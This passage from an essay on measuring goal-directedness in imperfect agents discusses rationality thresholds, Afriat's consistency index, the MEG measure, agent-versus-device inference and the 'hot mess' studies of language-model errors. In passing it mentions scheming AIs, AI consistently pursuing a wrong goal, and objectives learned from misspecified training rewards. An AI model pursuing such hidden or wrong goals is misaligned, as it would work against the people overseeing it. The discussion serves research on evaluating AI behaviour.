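| 120 | 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 140,000 years |
| 138 | 3.5 × 10⁴¹ | 37 billion years |

Cherniak took the universe to be 20 billion years old, so the computer could not have finished the table for 138 propositions even if it had started at the big bang. With the current estimate of just under 14 billion years, it could not have finished the table for 137 either. A human being has far more than 138 beliefs. Cherniak roughly estimated that an adult has about 100,000 entries of general knowledge alone.

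The calculation applies only to truth tables, which are a slow way to check consistency. Computer programs can often check much larger sets of beliefs by skipping most of the rows, although nobody has found a method that is fast for every set. Still, the calculation shows that nothing in the universe would have goals if having them required consistency guaranteed by truth tables. Cherniak adds that even attempting perfect consistency would be irrational, because an agent with limited time usually has something better to do.

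Requiring an agent only to attempt some appropriate actions is too easy a test, since a creature that acts at random will eventually do something appropriate for any set of beliefs and desires. Cherniak therefore also requires the agent to refrain from enough of the inappropriate actions, which he calls negative rationality. In the chess position described earlier, a player moving at random would choose the terrible move C one time in three, while Ruth chooses it one time in ten. Her avoidance of C is as much a sign of her goal as her preference for B.

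Under this condition, the original argument no longer works. Even if having a goal requires some rationality, it doesn't follow that an agent that usually fails has no goals. It may fail for reasons unrelated to its reasoning, or it may reason badly quite often while enough of its actions still make sense.

### Whether "some" is a usable threshold

Dennett asked what could guide our choice of a standard of rationality lower than perfection. In a passage that Stich quotes, he compared setting such a standard to adding an "Official Tolerance Rule" to chess, which would make a game legal if it contained no more than k illegal moves, even though any value of k would be arbitrary.

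The comparison is a little misleading. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal, but someone can break them and still be playing chess, as a beginner does when she moves her knight wrongly and has to take it back. Cherniak similarly distinguishes the inferences that a person ought to make from those that a person must make to have beliefs at all. He thinks that a person ought to make every feasible inference that seems useful, but that we still count people as having beliefs when they sometimes forget to make even obvious ones.

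Cherniak also thinks that psychology can make the threshold less arbitrary. We know roughly which inferences are easy for people, and that people rarely have all their beliefs in mind together. Failing to make an easy inference counts more against an agent's rationality than failing to make a hard one. If a man has in mind both that his landlord will be angry if he plays the trumpet and that he is playing it, it would be very odd for him not to conclude that his landlord will be angry. It would be less odd if he hadn't put the two thoughts together. By this standard, missing a checkmate twelve moves away doesn't count against Ruth's wanting to win. Overlooking a bishop she isn't thinking about counts slightly against it, and giving up her queen while looking straight at the bishop counts more.

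This gives us a way to weigh mistakes but doesn't produce a number. Cherniak doesn't require an agent to be able to make any particular inference, except perhaps a few very obvious ones, but it must be able to make some. He defends the vagueness by pointing out that we can usefully warn someone not to sit on an antique chair because it is fragile, without measuring how much weight it will bear. That is a fair reply for nearly all humans, who are well above any plausible threshold. It is less helpful for an unfamiliar kind of agent, because we have to know which inferences are easy for it before we can weigh its mistakes.

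A general threshold of rationality, such as Cherniak's condition, also can't establish which goals an agent has. His condition sets roughly how rational an agent must be to have beliefs and desires at all, and Ruth easily meets it. She gets dressed, catches the bus to the chess club and arrives on time. But she would do the same if she went only for the company, so none of this shows that she wants to win.

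*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes that talk of beliefs and desires is legitimate only if it unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. We could apply the same condition to particular goals. A thermostat may fail it, because a simple mechanical description already covers everything the thermostat does. But suppose Ruth castles, retreats her queen, offers a trade of rooks and spends the evening reading about endgames. These actions have little in common except that each seemed to her likely to help her win, and the condition doesn't require any of them to work.

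### Grading consistency

Economists can measure how far a person's choices depart from perfect consistency. Sydney Afriat proved that, assuming more of a good is always better, a finite set of purchases is free of a certain kind of contradiction exactly when the buyer could have been maximising some utility function. In the early 1970s he proposed an efficiency index for buyers who do contradict themselves. The index runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means no contradictions.

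Suppose Ruth has £10 a week to spend on refreshments for the club. In the first week, tea costs £1 and cake £2, and she buys 2 teas and 4 cakes. In the second week, tea costs £2 and cake £1, and she buys 4 teas and 2 cakes.

| | Cost of 2 teas and 4 cakes | Cost of 4 teas and 2 cakes | What she bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 (tea £1, cake £2) | £10 | £8 | 2 teas and 4 cakes |
| Week 2 (tea £2, cake £1) | £8 | £10 | 4 teas and 2 cakes |

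In each week, she spent £10 on the bundle she chose when the other cost £8. If she likes the bundle with more cake at least as much as the one with more tea, she wasted £2 in the second week. If she prefers the one with more tea, she wasted £2 in the first. Either way, in one of the weeks she could have bought something at least as good for 80 percent of what she spent, so her index is 0.8.

We calculate the index by gradually weakening what we infer from each choice. At level 1, we assume that Ruth prefers what she bought to anything she could have bought for less than £10. At level 0.9, we assume only that she prefers it to anything costing less than £9. Her two choices still conflict, because each rejected bundle cost £8. At level 0.8, we compare what she bought only with bundles costing less than £8, so the conflict disappears. The index is the highest level at which no conflict remains.

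To interpret Ruth's score of 0.8, we need to know how someone choosing at random would score. Suppose a random buyer always spends the full £10 and is equally likely to choose any division of it between tea and cake, including fractions. With these two sets of prices, the buyer's choices conflict only one time in nine, and the average score is 0.98. Ruth therefore scores worse than a random buyer usually does. Two choices are far too few to distinguish a purposeful buyer from a random one.

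Experimenters therefore ask for many more choices. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), the economists Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman asked 1,182 Dutch adults to divide each of 25 budgets between two accounts, which were equally likely to be the one that paid out. The consistency index averaged 0.88, compared with about 0.66 for simulated subjects who chose at random. An increase of one standard deviation in the index went with 15 to 19 percent more household wealth.

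A comparison with random choice is more informative than a fixed cut-off because it accounts for how demanding the test is. The cut-off of 0.95, which some economists treat as close enough to perfect, is only a convention. The average Dutch participant fell short of it, and nobody would conclude that the participants had no idea what they wanted.

Researchers have given the same kind of test to language models. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Yiting Chen, Tracy Xiao Liu, You Shan and Songfa Zhong asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets in tasks concerning risk, delayed payments, sharing with another person, and food. It was more consistent than human subjects in all four. Its consistency held up when they varied the randomness of its answers, but depended on how they worded the choices. That dependence on wording makes it harder to say that the model had one stable set of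 preferences, although people's choices also change with wording.

Even a perfect score shows only that some utility function fits the choices. A buyer who spends everything on tea and one who spends everything on cake both score 1. If we could design a similar test for chess, a player who always tried to lose might score as high as one who always tried to win. So we can't use the index to determine whether Ruth has a particular goal.

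A low score doesn't show that she has no goal, either. Suppose she wants to impress her guests by serving whatever is most expensive. She buys 5 cakes and no tea in the first week, and 5 teas and no cake in the second. Each week, she could have bought the other week's bundle for £5, so her index is 0.5, the lowest possible score with these prices and budgets. All her purchases serve her goal, but that goal depends on prices, and Afriat's method assumes that people care only about the goods.

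### Clean and messy goal-directedness

These tests depend only on an agent's choices, but agents can produce the same choices in different ways. In his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes clean from messy goal-directedness. An agent with clean goal-directedness has one part that specifies its goal and another that works out how to achieve it, so changing the goal in the first part would redirect the second. An agent with messy goal-directedness acts from a mix of habits, impulses and rules of thumb that are hard to sort into goals, beliefs and abilities.

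Carlsmith relates this question to "sphex-ish" behaviour, which looks purposeful but depends on brittle rules that stop working when circumstances change slightly. The name comes from a digger wasp that, in an often-repeated story, leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance to its burrow while it inspects the inside. If someone moves the cricket a few centimetres, the wasp drags it back and inspects the burrow again, and it may do this dozens of times. Carlsmith regards brittleness as a matter of degree. He thinks AlphaStar, a program trained to play the computer game StarCraft, is plausibly goal-directed to some extent, because it adapts to various situations in ways that tend to win, but is brittle in other respects.

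He puts people somewhere in the middle. They can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, but they also take a biscuit without deciding to when they walk past the jar. Messiness is not always a weakness. A bond trader with good instincts may do better than one who reasons through every trade, even though the same instincts would fail her in another market.

The distinction between clean and messy agents affects how badly an agent could do and still have a goal. Imagine a clean agent, a chess program that stores the goal of winning but looks only one move ahead. It loses to almost everyone. If we changed the stored goal to losing, it would start giving its pieces away, so the goal does influence its play. Now imagine a messy agent that has no stored goal and relies only on habits, such as castling early and keeping the queen protected. We could say that these habits are directed towards winning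 because together they tend to help. If hardly any of them ever helped, it would be unclear why the goal was winning rather than something else. A messy agent may therefore need to be better at pursuing its goal than a clean one before we can say that it has that goal.

Messiness also makes it harder to separate what an agent wants from what it can do. Carlsmith imagines two equally intelligent and fit applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob cares deeply about animals and wants the wages so that he can donate them to animal welfare. Fred doesn't care about animals or money but loves doing the work efficiently. Bob will probably do worse even if he tries his hardest, because he is gentler with the animals and distress distracts him. Someone who saw only his results might think that he lacked ability or wasn't trying, though the compassion that slows him down is also why he took the job.

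## Degrees of goal-directedness: how well a goal predicts behaviour

An onlooker could learn little from Bob's results about how hard he was trying, but might learn more from his choices. If assuming that he cares about animals helps us predict what he does on the farm, that is some evidence that he does care. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is a numerical measure based on this reasoning. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) designed it in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* to cover agents at every level of competence, so an agent can fail often and still get a positive score.

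### Scoring a mouse

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid. The cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse sees which side the cheese is on, then goes left or right. We can work out how directed the mouse is towards cheese in four steps.

1. Choose a utility function, here +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.
2. For each average utility that the mouse could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it.
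3. Choose whichever of these policies best predicts what the mouse does. The accuracy of a policy is the average natural logarithm (ln) of the probability it gave to the mouse's actual move.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a uniform guess, which gives each move a probability of 0.5.

The second step uses the most random policy to avoid assuming anything about the mouse except its goal and its success rate. If the mouse finds the cheese 80 percent of the time, the most random policy predicts that it will go towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, whichever side the cheese is on. The mouse could have the same success rate if it always succeeded when the cheese was on the right and succeeded 60 percent of the time when it was on the left, but predicting this would mean assuming that the mouse prefers the right as well as liking cheese.

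When the agent makes a single choice, each of these policies gives an action a probability proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of the action).

Here β is the rationality parameter, which sets how reliably the agent picks better actions over worse ones. If β is 0, all actions are equally likely. As β grows, the best action becomes more likely, and if β is infinite, the agent always takes it. The mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2β)), which is 0.8 when β is ln 2 (about 0.69). In tasks with many steps, the formula also accounts for the agent's later choices being imperfect.

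Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. The policy that does the same predicts the mouse's behaviour best, with an accuracy of 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform guess has an accuracy of ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19.

| Chance of going towards the cheese | Best β | Accuracy | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | −0.67 | 0.02 |
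| 0.8 | 0.69 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 1.47 | −0.20 | 0.49 |
| 1 | infinite | 0 | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues give the scores for 0.8 and 1, and the others follow from their definition.

Poor agents can count as goal-directed because we include every level of success. If we had compared the mouse only with a perfect one, we would have given a wrong move a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single mistake would have ruled out the goal.

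We can also score Ruth for the chess position from earlier, in which she plays B six times in ten, A three times and C once. The policy that predicts her best has a β of about 2.7 and plays B 57 percent of the time, A 34 percent and C 9 percent. Her MEG for winning is 0.20. The player who chooses the best move 34 percent of the time and each of the others 33 percent scores only about 0.00005, but this is still positive, so by this measure he is very slightly directed towards winning. We can't tell from his MEG whether he wants to win a little or wants it badly and plays very noisily, because β combines the strength of the desire with the noise in the play.

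Ruth's 0.20 and the mouse's 0.19 are close, but the scores have different maximums. The highest possible MEG is the logarithm of the number of options, added up over all the agent's decisions. It is 0.69 for the mouse's single choice, 6.9 for a mouse that makes ten such choices in a row, and 1.10 for Ruth's choice among three moves. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal instead of acting at random, and a longer task can provide more evidence.

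The score doesn't depend on the units of utility. If cheese were worth 2 instead of 1, the best β would be half as large and the predictions would be the same. An older method that MEG adapts does depend on the units when a researcher supplies the utility function, because it in effect fixes β at 1. Its accuracy in predicting a perfect mouse would be −0.13 if cheese were worth 1 and −0.018 if it were worth 2, so changing the scale alone would make the mouse seem more directed towards the cheese.

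### A mistaken mouse and a contrary one

A mouse that always goes left because it is convinced that the cheese is there gets the cheese half the time. A policy that goes towards the cheese with any probability other than 0.5 predicts this mouse worse than a uniform guess does, because it loses more accuracy when the cheese is on one side than it gains when the cheese is on the other. The mouse's MEG is therefore 0, the same as if it tossed a coin.

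This seems wrong for a mouse that wants cheese. MEG relates the mouse's choices to where the cheese is, but they depend on where the mouse thinks it is. If we replace the real position in the model with the mouse's belief, the mouse's score rises to 0.69. But a mouse that turns left out of habit would behave the same way, and we could give it the same score by inventing a belief for it. We would need independent evidence of what the mouse believes, such as whether it goes right after watching someone move the cheese.

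A mouse that always moves away from the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the same as one that always reaches it. This is because MEG allows β to be negative, and a negative β makes worse actions more likely than better ones. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result because always avoiding the cheese is no more likely to be an accident than always reaching it. They add that we could give a negative score to any policy that does worse than random choice, in which case this mouse would score −0.69.

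The sign would show that the mouse's choices work against getting cheese, but not why. The mouse may be afraid of cheese, or it may want cheese but have mixed up which smell leads to it. By contrast, a player who loses every game because her opponents are too strong can still have a positive score with a positive sign, because MEG compares her moves with the other moves she could have made.

### Random slips and easy goals

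MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. On 30 percent of moves, wind carries the agent one square further up than it intended. The agent gains 10 points at the goal, loses 10 on a cliff square and loses 1 on any other square.

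In the first experiment, the agents acted at random for a set share of the time and otherwise took the best action. The score for the game's own utility function fell from 2.4 when 10 percent of actions were random to 0.20 at 50 percent, and was close to zero from 70 percent upwards. The researchers also used a neural network to search for whichever utility function best predicted each agent's behaviour. The score for that function fell from 26.1 to 2.9 and then to about 0.1 over the same range.

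Taking random actions one time in ten removed most of the agent's score on the game's own utility function, which was 37.8 when it always took the best action. By comparison, a mouse that goes the wrong way one time in ten still has a MEG of 0.37, more than half the maximum. The agent's score probably fell by a larger proportion because the formula for β assumes that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, while an agent acting at random steps off a cliff as readily as it makes a harmless detour. To allow for the falls, β has to be so low that the formula predicts nearly random behaviour everywhere else. The much higher score from the search fits this explanation, since a utility function that penalised falling less would predict the same agent better. Ruth may score badly for the same reason, however much she wants to win, if she loses her queen through inattention as often as she loses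 a pawn.

The second experiment used agents that always acted optimally, and made the goal easier by extending it from one square to as many as four.

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the actual goal | MEG for the best goal the search found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With a larger goal, more policies do well, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. The score for the actual goal fell by about half overall, though it rose slightly between three squares and four. The score from the search stayed high because the agents headed for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal that included only those squares predicted their behaviour better. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the search may miss the best utility function. This seems to have happened when the goal was a single square, because the search's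 score was lower than the actual goal's.

### Which goals to test

To compute MEG, researchers must be able to run different policies in the agent's environment, and the calculation may be impractical for large problems. More fundamentally, the score depends on what they choose to measure. If we allow any utility function over the agent's own actions, every agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score. The always-left mouse is perfectly directed towards going left. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring how directed a language model is towards the text it writes would tell us little. The score may also be misleadingly low if we leave out the thing an agent cares about, so a low score means only that we haven't found evidence of goal-directedness.

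One of their theorems makes the choice a little easier. If an agent's decisions affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate state, its MEG for the intermediate state is at least as high as its MEG for the outcome. Ruth's move affects the result of the game only through the position it leaves on the board, so she must be at least as directed towards reaching certain positions as she is towards winning. We can therefore look for signs of her goal in the positions she reaches, even if she never wins.

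In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard object that a measure like MEG can't separate having a goal from being able to reach it. They imagine the mouse's grid with no cheese in it. Nothing the mouse does can then affect whether it gets cheese, so it scores 0 whether it searches every corner or wanders about. MacDermott and colleagues prove that any agent scores 0 for a goal it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the mouse's score therefore doesn't show that it isn't looking for cheese.

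They then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. A mouse that wanted to fall in would behave the same as one that hadn't noticed the hole. Both examples resemble the scientists looking for an element that doesn't exist, and the same remedy applies. We can put cheese in the grid on some days, or give the mouse a way to escape the black hole, and see what it does. The measure would then depend on behaviour in several environments. MacDermott and colleagues suggest something similar to address another weakness, which is that two almost identical agents can get very different scores if a single early choice takes them to different parts of the environment.

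Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that we can say precisely which goal an agent has. They give the example of a tennis player who may want to win, or to win within a certain number of minutes. We can add another condition to any goal we describe. A mouse that goes for the cheese may want this piece or any piece, and it may want to eat it now, save it for later, or keep it from another mouse.

If all the cheese the mouse has met is yellow, the goals of getting cheese and of getting something yellow predict the same behaviour and have the same MEG. We can distinguish them by offering the mouse white cheese and a yellow sponge. No series of tests can rule out every more specific goal, since each test leaves some conditions unchanged. This may not matter much in practice, because we usually have only a few goals in mind and can design tests to separate them. For example, we might want to know whether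 the tennis player would take longer over a match to be surer of winning, but not care whether she also prefers to win on Tuesdays.

Measuring goals is even harder when there are other agents. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice that can smell the same cheese and watch each other move. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or just bad at following a scent. The answer depends on what each mouse thinks the other will do, and the calculations quickly become impractical as the number of possible decisions grows. An outside observer faces the same problem, because a move that looks incompetent when we consider one mouse alone may be a good trick against a rival.

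MacDermott and colleagues think that looking inside the agent, instead of at its behaviour, could eventually have advantages. Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical, partly because different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that other classifiers might have succeeded, so the experiment shows only that goals can be hard to find in a network's weights.

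We can't give an agent a single score for goal-directedness without choosing a goal and an environment. But once we have chosen them, how well the goal predicts the agent's behaviour is a fact about the agent. For example, it may be a fact about a mouse that its choices follow the position of the cheese 80 percent of the time. This counts against the view that goal-directedness has no objective measure and that a score reflects only how well a formal model fits a system.

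### Agents and devices

Many systems behave very regularly without having a goal, and an assumed goal may predict their behaviour better than a uniform guess just because it happens to fit the regularity. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses a harder test. It compares the hypothesis that a system is an agent, which chooses actions to further a goal, with the hypothesis that it is a device, which responds to its inputs according to fixed rules.

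Orseau and colleagues compared two hypotheses about a system that moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. If the system was a device, it chose each step based on its previous step and the contents of the square in front of it, following one of about 10¹⁴ possible sets of rules. If it was an agent, it was heading for one of the balloons and usually took a best step towards it. They allowed for random deviations in both cases and averaged over all the possibilities under each hypothesis. They started by treating the two hypotheses as equally likely, then used Bayes' rule to update the probabilities according to how well each predicted the system's path.

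The table gives the negative log probability of each path, so a lower figure means a better prediction. The figures for a uniform guess are the number of steps multiplied by ln 4, and the others come from Orseau and colleagues.

| Path | Uniform guess | Device | Agent | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 34.7 | 18.0 | 37.5 | almost 0 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 91.5 | 83.5 | 72.0 | almost 1 |
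| Moving at random for 100 steps | 138.6 | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

The second path is a clear case of pursuing a goal badly, since it was nearly twice as long as it needed to be. The odds in favour of an agent were still about 98,000 to 1. Orseau and colleagues explain that the difficulty of reaching the blue balloon outweighed the inefficiency of the route.

The random path shows why we shouldn't treat everything that fails the test as a device. The method gave the path a 0.92 probability of coming from a device, but only because it compared just two hypotheses, agent and device. A uniform guess predicts the path better than either, so the path provides no good evidence for the device's rules or the agent's goals.

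Another path ran along the walls. A very simple rule, to turn whenever there is a wall in front, predicts this system's behaviour just as well as the goal of avoiding walls does. The comparison can also favour describing a system as an agent even when we know that it only reacts. Orseau and colleagues mention the part of AlphaGo that proposes moves without searching ahead. A full mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers, while the goal of winning at Go takes one sentence to state.

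Under this method, as under MEG, the mouse that always goes left does not count as goal-directed, whatever it believes. A rule to go left predicts its behaviour perfectly, so the observer will conclude that it is a device. The method can, however, recognise an agent that changes its goal. In one example, a path headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to another. Modelling the system as an agent with a single fixed goal predicted this path much worse than modelling it as a device (92.1 against 64.5, where lower is better), so an observer who assumed a fixed goal would have concluded that the system had none. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change occasionally, the agent model's score improved to 30.3.

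### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

These methods use an agent's mistakes mainly to judge how well a goal predicts its behaviour. The mistakes may also form a pattern, which we can see if the agent attempts the same task many times. Suppose Ruth again guesses the number of sweets in a jar of 100, and forgets each guess before the next.

| Her guesses | Average guess | Bias² | Variance | Average squared error |
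|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 80, 80, 80 | 80 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 80, 120, 80, 120 | 100 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 80, 100, 80, 100 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Bias is the distance between her average guess and the truth, so it measures errors that repeat. Variance measures how far her guesses scatter around their own average. The average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance. Her guesses are equally far off in the first two rows, but averaging them would give the right answer only in the second.

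The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) was interested in this distinction because many fears about advanced AI concern a machine that consistently pursues the wrong goal. He thought a machine might instead fail as people often do, by acting inconsistently and undermining itself. His "hot mess theory of intelligence" holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

He tested the idea by surveying 14 scientists he knew. From their answers he compiled a list of 60 AI models, living things, well-known people and human organisations. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Coherence meant roughly how well a single fixed utility function could explain an entry's behaviour and how far it avoided undermining itself. He did not tell his subjects the hypothesis. The more intelligent entries ranked as less coherent within each of three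 categories: living things, organisations and AI models. The raters also judged AI models much less coherent than living things of similar intelligence.

Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study and listed several ways it could mislead. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may have interpreted the term differently. They may also have judged intelligent creatures incoherent because they didn't understand the creatures' behaviour. A crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone, but we understand fewer of its actions. Anyone who judges an unfamiliar agent by its apparent failures could make the same mistake.

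Other critics questioned what would follow if Sohl-Dickstein were right. In an online discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a commenter took the argument to assume that an agent can harm another only if it is the more coherent of the two. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* proposes asking how much influence a system has on its environment instead of how coherent it is. Sohl-Dickstein had acknowledged that a more intelligent agent might be less coherent and still achieve more, if its abilities grew fast enough.

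### Scattered errors in language models

In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, replaced the survey with measurements. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For programming, they recorded which tests each attempt passed and compared that with passing all of them. Their measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It ranges from 0, when the errors are the same on every attempt, to 1, when they vary with no consistent pattern.

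Error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning, or the number of actions they took, in every setting Hägele and colleagues measured. This is partly because models reason for longer about harder questions. But when the researchers split the answers to each question into a longer half and a shorter half, the longer answers varied much more, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

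The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Variance made up a smaller share of their errors on easy questions and tended to make up a larger share on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe the latter trend as noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of various sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. They suggest that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to keep to it over a long series of steps. If so, the larger networks had the right objective but pursued it unreliably.

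The researchers concluded that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to be inconsistent, more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. They made an exception for cases where developers reward the wrong thing during training. As models become more capable, they may pursue that wrong objective with less variance, so that nearly all the remaining error is bias.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* disputes both the results and the conclusion. Its author points out that in most of the experiments, larger models were no more incoherent than smaller ones. For Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. The measure also ignores how large the total error is. A model that almost never makes a mistake may be pursuing a goal very effectively, yet its error-incoherence can be close to 1. A broken model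 that gives the same answer to every question has an error-incoherence of 0, though it isn't pursuing anything.

The same critic notes that bias can come from a lack of ability. The small networks in the imitation experiment kept making the same kind of error, even though their training had not given them a different goal. This is a good objection to treating every repeated error as a sign of the wrong goal. It applies equally to people, since Ruth will make the same blunder in every game if she has misunderstood how pawns capture.

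One of the researchers replied that some of the writing had overstated the implications, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they measured. The researcher distinguished this from consistency within a single attempt, which they had not studied. The distinction matters for goals because a model's errors would be scattered across attempts if it pursued a different goal each time, even if it were perfectly consistent within each attempt, and also if it pursued the same goal throughout but kept making mistakes.

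### Does scatter count against a goal?

We can compare this measure with MEG by applying both to the mice. Hägele and colleagues also used a version of error-incoherence based on squared errors. For a mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability p, this version gives a squared bias of 2(1 − p)² and a variance of 2p(1 − p). The total is 2(1 − p), so the share due to variance is p.

| Mouse | MEG for cheese | Share of error due to variance |
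|---|---|---|
| Goes towards the cheese 95 percent of the time | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| Goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time | 0.19 | 0.8 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |

Among the first three mice, the one most clearly trying to get cheese has the most scattered errors. It usually goes the right way, so its few mistakes are nearly all variance. Scatter alone therefore isn't evidence against a goal. The table also distinguishes the coin-tosser from the always-left mouse, though both have a MEG score of 0. The always-left mouse makes the same mistake whenever the cheese is on the right, which gives us a reason to look for a habit or a false belief behind it.

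To interpret scattered failures, we need to know whether the attempts favour the goal. Suppose a language model answering a question with four options picks the right one 40 percent of the time and each wrong one 20 percent of the time. It fails more often than it succeeds, and its MEG for answering correctly is only 0.05, but it favours the right answer over each wrong one. If we asked it many times and took the most common answer, we would almost certainly get the right one. Repeated asking would not help if the model picked each option 25 percent of the time.

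Taking a majority vote over repeated attempts can help distinguish noise from the absence of any tendency towards the goal. A mouse that goes the right way 80 percent of the time would be right 90 percent of the time with a vote over three attempts, and 99 percent with eleven. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to science questions. The variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. They note that this method is often impractical for actions in the world, because an agent usually can't return to where it started and try again.

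If voting brings out the right answer, the agent's choices must have contained some information about it, but the agent may still have the goal even if voting doesn't help. A blindfolded mouse that badly wants the cheese will go the right way half the time, however many attempts we count, and so will one with no interest in cheese. We could tell them apart only by taking off the blindfolds.

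## Inability, low effort and false belief: experiments on language models

Most of an agent's limits are harder to remove than a blindfold, but we may be able to measure them and then see how much of its ability the agent uses. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* takes this approach, and scores a language model by how fully it uses its capabilities to pursue the goal in its instructions.

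### Allowing for ability

The score is

(actual performance − random performance) / (predicted ceiling − random performance).

Actual performance is the agent's competence, and the predicted ceiling is an estimate of its capability. An agent scores 1 if it reaches its ceiling and 0 if it does no better than random choice.

Suppose random play on a task averages 10 points and perfect play averages 20. If an agent's ceiling is 16 and it averages 14.5, it has gained 4.5 of the 6 points above chance within its reach, so it scores 0.75. If it averages 16, it scores 1, even though perfect play would average 4 points more.

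| Predicted ceiling | Average result | Progress from random to perfect play | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.5 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 20 | 16 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 16 | 8 | −0.20 | −0.33 |

Two of these agents average 16 points, but only the one that can score at most 16 is doing its best. MEG does not adjust for ability, so a mouse with a poor sense of smell will usually have a lower MEG for cheese than a mouse with a good one, however hard each tries.

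In the chess position from earlier, random play averages −0.4, Ruth averages −0.23, and she could average −0.12 if she concentrated. Her score is therefore 0.17/0.28, or about 0.61.

The formula can't score an agent with no relevant ability, such as the blindfolded mouse, because the agent's ceiling is the same as random play and we would have to divide by zero. If the ceiling is only slightly above random play, small errors can change the score a lot. An agent that averages 10.4 points scores 0.8 if its ceiling is 10.5, but only 0.4 if we mistakenly put the ceiling at 11.

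### Measuring and stacking blocks

The researchers built tasks out of parts that they could also test separately, to find the best performance a model is capable of. The tasks use a simulated world with three, four or five blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres high. The model writes an action, such as measuring a block or stacking one on another, and the program returns the result.

In the information-gathering task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each measurement has a typical error of a tenth of the block's height, and the model is told that measuring a block several times gives a better idea of its height. Suppose two of the blocks are 9 and 9.5 centimetres high. A model that measures each once will get them in the wrong order about 35 percent of the time. Averaging nine measurements of each block reduces this to about 13 percent.

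The researchers also gave each model a task in which it only had to estimate the height of one block. They used the results to calculate the ceiling as follows.

1. Take the true heights of the blocks from one of the model's attempts at the tower.
2. Add to each height an error drawn at random from those the model made when estimating a height was its only task.
3. Choose the two blocks that now seem tallest, and record how tall a tower they really make.
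4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the average.

Choosing two blocks at random gives the average for random performance. The other three tasks work in a similar way.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest tower of two blocks | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, making the lower one as tall as possible | Listing arrangements, working out their heights, choosing the best |
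| Plan and execute | Choose an arrangement in the same way and then build it | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do all this with blocks of unknown height | All five |

In the last two tasks, each building step has a 20 percent chance that a random action replaces the one the model chose, and a 20 percent chance that the reply includes an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The tasks are otherwise small. Even five blocks can form two towers in only 15 ways, ignoring the order of the blocks within each tower.

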